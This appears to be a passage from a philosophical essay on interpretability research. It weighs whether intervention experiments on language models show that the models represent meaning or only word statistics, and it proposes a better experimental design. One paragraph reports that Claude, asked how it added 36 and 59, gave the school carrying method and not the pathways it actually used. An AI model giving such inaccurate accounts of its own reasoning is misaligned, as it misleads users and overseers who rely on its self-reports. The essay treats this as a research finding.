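Many units responded to a simple numerical pattern. One unit responded when the answer was between 4 and 6, and it raised the scores of "5", "05" and "005". It also raised the scores of some irrelevant numbers, such as "948", so it could not reliably give the right answer alone. But imprecise rules can combine to produce a precise answer. For 47 + 36, one unit might raise the scores of numbers in the eighties and another might raise the scores of numbers ending in 3. Together they would raise the score of 83 the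 most, although neither unit has added the two numbers.

When the researchers switched off units that followed a certain rule, accuracy fell most on problems that the rule applied to. They concluded that a collection of such rules explains most of the models' success at these problems, and that the models use neither a general method of addition nor a memorised table of sums.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer while another calculated the last digit, 5. But when they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it explained the sum the way people write about arithmetic, using the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, instead of describing the pathways it had used.

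These results count against the claim that the models, like the small network that learned to add on a circle, grasp addition as a single principle. They are less clearly evidence for the Statistical Hypothesis. A rule about whether an answer is in the eighties concerns the size of a number, and the strings "79" and "80" share no digits even though the numbers are adjacent. People also estimate the size of a sum and check its last digit, and we do not conclude from this that they are insensitive to what numerals mean.

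### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model may also make excellent predictions without finding the principle behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it predicted new paths accurately. According to Newton, these paths result from a force

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had found anything like this law.

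The researchers trained the model a little further, this time to output the force on a planet at each point of its path. They reasoned that how a model extends a few examples to new cases reveals what it has already learned. Someone who knew Newton's law would need only a few examples to see what the task was. The model did not extend the examples according to that law. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit its predicted forces, the result made no physical sense.

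This method tests how a model adapts to a new task and does not intervene on its activations as it predicts an orbit. The model could therefore contain useful information about forces that the further training failed to bring out. But a later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), notes that gravitational forces did not emerge in the transformer's internal representations either, even with 20 billion tokens of training data. It argues that inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model's design and training, help determine which account of the world the model learns. The failure may therefore come from a certain way of training transformers and not from transformers in general.

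The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a grasp of underlying principles, but it does not show that the original model responded only to superficial patterns. Kepler could describe the paths of the planets without knowing the law that explains them, and his descriptions were still about planets. A model might similarly represent a planet's position and speed without representing force. The experiment leaves open whether the model's predictions depend on internal states about the planets.

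The main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What happened | Which explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello: Li and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues | The model's record of one square | It predicted moves that were legal on the edited board | States about the board, with possible shortcuts late in the game |
| Robot programs: Jin and Rinard | What the probe had to find, not the model's activations | Probes did worse with the new meanings | States about the robot, but with no test of whether the model uses them |
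| Dallas: Lindsey and colleagues | "Texas" features to "California" features | "Austin" became "Sacramento" | Two steps over direct association, but not meaning over all word patterns |
| Three languages: Anthropic | Features for opposites to features for synonyms | Claude gave a synonym in each language | States that are not tied to the words of one language |
| Beliefs: Prakash and colleagues | Labels linking characters, objects and contents | Answers followed the copied labels | Structured tracking of a story over simple word association |
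| J-space: Gurnee and colleagues | Suppressed states linked to words the model might say | Fluency survived, but complex reasoning suffered | A role for these states in harder reasoning, less clearly in fluent writing |
| Arithmetic: Nikankin and colleagues | Switched off units that followed partial rules | Accuracy fell on the matching problems | Many partial rules over one general method |
| Orbits: Vafa and colleagues | Gave the model further training on forces | The forces it predicted fitted no sensible law | Accurate prediction without Newton's law |

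## What intervention experiments leave undecided

Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by replacing its "Texas" features with "California" features. To conclude from such a result that a model meets Titus's functioning criterion, we have to know that the features belong to the model and aren't a product of the method used to find them, that they represent a place and not a pattern in text, and that features like them typically drive what the model does.

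### Whether the structure is in the network or in the map

Philosophers discussed a version of the first problem before anyone intervened on a language model. Hilary Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) attacked the idea that an object runs a program whenever some mapping pairs the object's states with the program's, because it implies that almost any object runs almost any program. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock warms in the sun from 20 degrees to 21, 22 and 23. If we count 20 and 22 degrees as A and 21 and 23 degrees as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. The same method works for a longer program, as long as the rock passes through enough different states and we list which program state each one counts as.

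David Chalmers answered, as Geiger and colleagues explain, that the object's parts must correspond to parts of the program, with matching causal relations among them. The rock fails this test because the list covers only what the rock happened to do. Causal abstraction compares a network with a simple model under matching interventions. It has the same requirement, so it might seem to rule out trivial matches.

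Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it does not, unless researchers restrict the alignment map. A researcher uses the map, *φ*, to translate a layer's activations, *h*, into new coordinates. She replaces one coordinate with its value from another input and translates back:

*h*′ = *φ*⁻¹(*φ*(*h*) with one coordinate replaced).

A rotation is a simple map of this kind. The theorem allows any reversible map, however complicated, and makes five assumptions:

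- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to pair one with each variable in the algorithm and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that performs the task, some map makes the network agree with the algorithm on every swap. This map in effect runs the algorithm itself. Because each input leaves a unique pattern, the map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable from it and store the result in one coordinate. After the swap, it can translate the coordinates into activations that produce the required output.

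This would mean that researchers couldn't make Titus's comparison by counting successful swaps. An algorithm whose steps followed word meanings and one whose steps followed word statistics would both score 100 per cent if they gave the same answers on the task.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them from examples. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs have the same relation. With linear maps, the network matched the expected algorithm much less well in its third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to reveal where the network stored the results of its comparisons. With flexible non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. Even a network with random parameters agreed with the algorithm on more than 80 per cent of swaps.

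They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and picks the other. Models with random parameters matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps. These models had learned nothing about names or giving, so the map must have supplied the algorithm's steps.

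The difficulty of learning the maps, which Geiger and colleagues stress, arose mainly with one algorithm, which copied the first input and did everything else in a single step. The maps learned for this algorithm agreed with it on only about half the swaps, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Most of the other maps were learnable.

### Linear maps and misleading directions

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to run an algorithm by themselves. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case where researchers had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables. In the experiment with names, linear maps also tracked the largest model's real ability during training more closely than non-linear maps did. Sutter, Minder and their co-authors found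 this suggestive but could not formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis.

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". They add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but no later part of the model uses its value. This value is the first of two numbers, and it is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second number controls the verb. The model writes "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. A sentence about one man might give (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about one woman (1, −0.5), and the model writes "is" after both.

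Copying the first number from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence has no effect. But we can also use a linear map to treat the sum of the two numbers as a single variable. The sum is −1.5 for the "man" sentence and 0.5 for the "woman" sentence. We can raise the first sum to 0.5 by adding 1 to each number, which changes (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5) and keeps the difference between them the same. The model now writes "are". The sum therefore seems to be a state through which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the model follows no such rule.

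Sutter and colleagues call a spurious state like this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction cleanly separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the gaps between groups of activations are large enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They also produced the effect with gender and verbs in a real language model, Pythia-1B.

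Their other main example is more worrying because the false hypothesis is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens, and researchers had proposed that models represent this step. If Llama-3.1-8B does, switching the carry off should change its answer from 91 to 81. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a state that behaved in this way. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map had used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. The researchers could control the model's sums through the first two dimensions, but the model hardly needed them to add. (A backup mechanism may have taken over, so the test is not conclusive.)

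The result continues a dispute that began in 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions could create an "interpretability illusion". According to Sutter and colleagues, the illusion comes from combining two directions, one that separates the inputs but does not affect the output, and a dormant one that can change the output but does not separate the inputs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention can use a direction that later layers ignore and still be faithful to the model. For instance, if a layer stores a fact as (0.8, 0.6) and the next layer uses only the first number, copying both numbers also copies the unused 0.6, but the pair is still how the model stores the fact.

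Wu and colleagues are right that the presence of an unused direction proves little. It matters more whether the two directions work together when nobody intervenes. In the example of gender and verbs they do not, so the intervention creates the link it appears to reveal. This worry seems smaller for Othello-GPT than for an experiment that turns one word into another, because each edit to the model's record of the board had to produce a whole set of legal moves.

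### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map, even a contrived one, that gives researchers the right kind of control over the network. But they deny that every claim that a network implements an algorithm explains much.

One example is a circuit that judges whether two pairs have the same relation, meaning that both match or both don't, without comparing the second pair on its own. One part, *D*₁, is 1 if the first pair matches, and another, *D*₂, calculates the final answer from all four inputs. We can define a variable for the second pair by counting it as matching whenever *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. For example, if the first pair matches and the second does not, *D*₁ is 1 and *D*₂ is 0, so the variable correctly indicates a mismatch. But to make the circuit treat the first pair as matching, we have to hold *D*₁ at 1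 and also rewire *D*₂ to depend only on the last two inputs. Many people would deny that the original circuit compares each pair and then compares the results.

In the example, it is also hard to say where the circuit compares the second pair. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under matching interventions does not establish where each of the simple model's variables is in the network. This matters for Titus's criterion because it is hard to ask what a state stands for without knowing which state we mean.

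Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation helps predict what a system will do in unexamined situations. If a child compares shapes and faces by the general algorithm, she should also succeed when the second pair is arrows pointing up or down. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating causal variables with linear maps helped them predict how language models would handle new versions of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price falls between two numbers might or might not still be able to when the currency changes.

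Testing whether a map generalises exposes some trivial matches. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues learned a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match with the untrained model broke down. With a fully trained model, a non-linear map still gave a perfect match, and a linear map gave a fairly good one.

But new examples of the same kind are not always enough, because the parasite features also worked on test sentences that the researchers had not used to learn the map. The better test in that case is to predict what the model writes without intervention. If gender determined the number of the verb, the model would write "the woman are", and it does not. For addition, ordinary behaviour fits the false explanation just as well as a true one, so researchers also have to check whether the model can still add correctly without the state.

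These requirements suit Titus's criterion, because she asks for the best causal explanation, not just one that some map makes possible. But they favour any explanation that predicts well, and a statistical explanation could predict well too.

### A place or a pattern in text

Suppose researchers use a simple mapping to find an internal "Texas" state in a model, the state has the predicted effect on new prompts, and the model can no longer name the right capital without it. The state would then be part of how the model works, but it could still represent either Texas or the way the word "Texas" occurs in writing.

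Geiger and colleagues explain how a state in the middle of a system can get its content from its causal role. When a child compares two faces, one of her internal states means "those two faces have the same expression" because it depends on the faces and affects her answer in the right way. But they assume for simplicity that the child's inputs already represent faces. The same explanation would work for Claude if "Dallas" already stood for a city when it entered the model.

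An externalist could grant this because of the word's history. Someone who doubts it can describe the input as a string of tokens and the output as a prediction of the next one. The middle state's role is then to indicate passages in which "Austin" tends to follow "capital". The causal relations are the same under both descriptions, so a successful swap fits either one.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises a similar problem for research on whether models represent truth. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on sentences labelled "true" and "false". Most of the true sentences may also be reasonable, or widely believed by experts, so the labels would hardly change if she were labelling for one of those properties instead. The problem is worse for "Texas" and "text about Texas", because ordinary writing almost never separates them.

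*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports a small intervention experiment that leaves open whether activations carry meaning. The experiment took a model's activations for a question, used a trained network to translate them into the form used by a second model, and inserted them while the second model was writing. For one pair of models, the second model's output was closest to the original question in 23 per cent of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted activations came from a different question. Two other pairs showed no such effect. Cárdenas Piepereit interprets the positive result as transfer of the vehicle and not of meaning. One modest effect in three pairs is weak evidence even of that. A stronger effect would still not have shown that the activations carry meaning, since the two models might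 only share a way of recording patterns in text.

### Moving Dallas to California

To separate the two contents, we need a case in which the facts under discussion differ from the usual patterns of words. For example, we could give the model a story in which Dallas is a city in California, then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

If the model follows what the story means, it should answer "Sacramento". "Dallas" should lead to the model's internal representation of California, and replacing that representation with the one for Texas should change the answer to "Austin". If the model instead relies on which capital usually appears with "Dallas", it should answer "Austin" even before the replacement.

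Neither answer would settle whether the model understands the story. The simple association predicts "Austin", but a model that understood the story might also give this answer if it took the question to be about the real Dallas. "Sacramento" counts against the simple association, but the story contains the word "California", and "Sacramento" often appears near "California" and "capital". A defender of the Statistical Hypothesis could therefore replace the first statistic with another that also fits the swap inside the model, such as a tendency to name the capital of the last state mentioned.

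We can make the second statistic fail as well by changing the story:

| What the story states | Answer that follows the story | Capital usually found with "Dallas" | Capital of the last state named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas is in California. | Sacramento | Austin | Sacramento |
| Dallas is in California and Oakland is in Texas. | Sacramento | Austin | Austin |
| Dallas is in Texas and Oakland is in California. | Austin | Austin | Sacramento |
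| Dallas is no longer in Texas but in the state that contains Los Angeles. | Sacramento | Austin | Austin |

The two stories about Dallas and Oakland contain the same words, so a system that ignored word order could not answer both correctly. The word "California" does not appear in the last story. A model that answered all four correctly would not be using either of the two statistics, but a more complicated statistic could still explain its answers, perhaps one that links "in the state that contains" to the capitals found near the next city's name.

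A defender would have to test each new statistic on further stories, as with the story in which Texas moves its capital to Waco. A statistic that kept succeeding would have to change with every new statement about where Dallas was. It would then track the city's location in the story, and calling it a statistic would no longer distinguish it from a representation of that location.

Success would still leave open the question of reference. The California Dallas in the story does not exist, so the model's state would not be tracking a real city. The experiment tests whether the model draws the right conclusions from what the story states, which bears on inferential semantics. Someone who thinks understanding "Dallas" requires a connection to the actual city would need other evidence.

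### How much of the behaviour the experiments cover

Titus's criterion requires that content typically drives what a system does, so a few convincing cases do not show that a system meets it. The method that Lindsey and colleagues used worked well on only about a quarter of their prompts. Even on short, simple prompts, it captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, according to Anthropic's summary. In one layer of Othello-GPT, a far smaller model, short rules described fewer than half the units well.

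These figures measure different things, and none of them measures the share of a model's behaviour that content drives. Suppose researchers study 100 prompts, explain the answers to 25 and find that content drove 20 of those. Content might have driven none of the other 75 answers or all of them, so its share could be anywhere from 20 to 95 per cent, even for those 100 prompts.

Researchers prefer short questions with one clear answer, because they can then predict exactly how swapping an internal state should change the answer. But many people ask chatbots to revise a letter or discuss a problem at length, and there may be no single state whose replacement should turn one good reply into another. We can understand how a model names capitals and still know little about how it decides which paragraph of a letter to cut.

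### Whether interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that looking inside models is too fragile a method unless researchers combine it with tests of behaviour in many settings. They examine studies that look for beliefs, desires and intentions in language models. Such a study begins by listing features that a belief should have, such as usually being accurate, fitting with other beliefs, appearing across different subjects and guiding behaviour. If an internal state has these features, the researchers conclude that it is a belief.

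But a different kind of state could have the same features. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. A builder who thinks a rope is probably sound may treat it as unsafe when someone's life depends on it, yet use it to tie down a load of sand. What she accepts changes with the stakes, even when the evidence, and so her belief, stays the same. To tell whether acceptance or belief is guiding her, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and watch what she does. Friedman and Duede think existing probes are much too coarse to make this distinction in a model.

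Conclusions about how language models represent truth have shifted as researchers tested more kinds of sentence. After Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements, Bürger and colleagues found two directions in the activations related to truth, one that generalised to new subjects and another that depended on whether a sentence was affirmative or negative. Researchers who tested only a narrow range of sentences could easily have mistaken the second direction for the first.

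Friedman and Duede's argument applies more directly to probes than to interventions, and more directly to beliefs than to the meanings of words. They would still use tools for looking inside models, alongside tests of behaviour, and they do not claim that behaviour alone can settle the issue.

Under the proposal, researchers would test the same intervention on the "Texas" state across many tasks. If this internal state stands for Texas, replacing it with the one for California should affect answers about neighbouring states, time zones and coastlines as well as capitals, at least where the model uses it for those questions. If only the answer about the capital changed, the internal state would look more like a link between a few words. A broad change would be better evidence that it stands for Texas, but text about California also contains all these facts, so the stories about relocated cities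 would still be needed.

### What a better experiment would need

An experiment that could decide between meaning and word statistics would combine several precautions that existing studies have mostly taken separately:

- The researchers would write down two causal models before looking at the results, one whose steps follow what the text means and one whose steps follow a specific statistic. They would also fix the kind of map they were going to use, and use the same kind for both.
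- They would choose inputs on which the two models predict different answers, such as stories that put familiar cities in unfamiliar states, and score both models on the same swaps.
- They would run the whole procedure on a network with random parameters, and again with a rule that the trained model plainly does not follow. A high score in either case would mean that the method was too permissive.
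- They would delete the state to see whether the model needs it, and look for backup mechanisms if the deletion had little effect.
- They would learn the map from one set of names and one task, then test it on other names, other wordings and other tasks.
- To find out what typically drives the model, they would draw some prompts at random from ordinary use and report the ones they could not explain.
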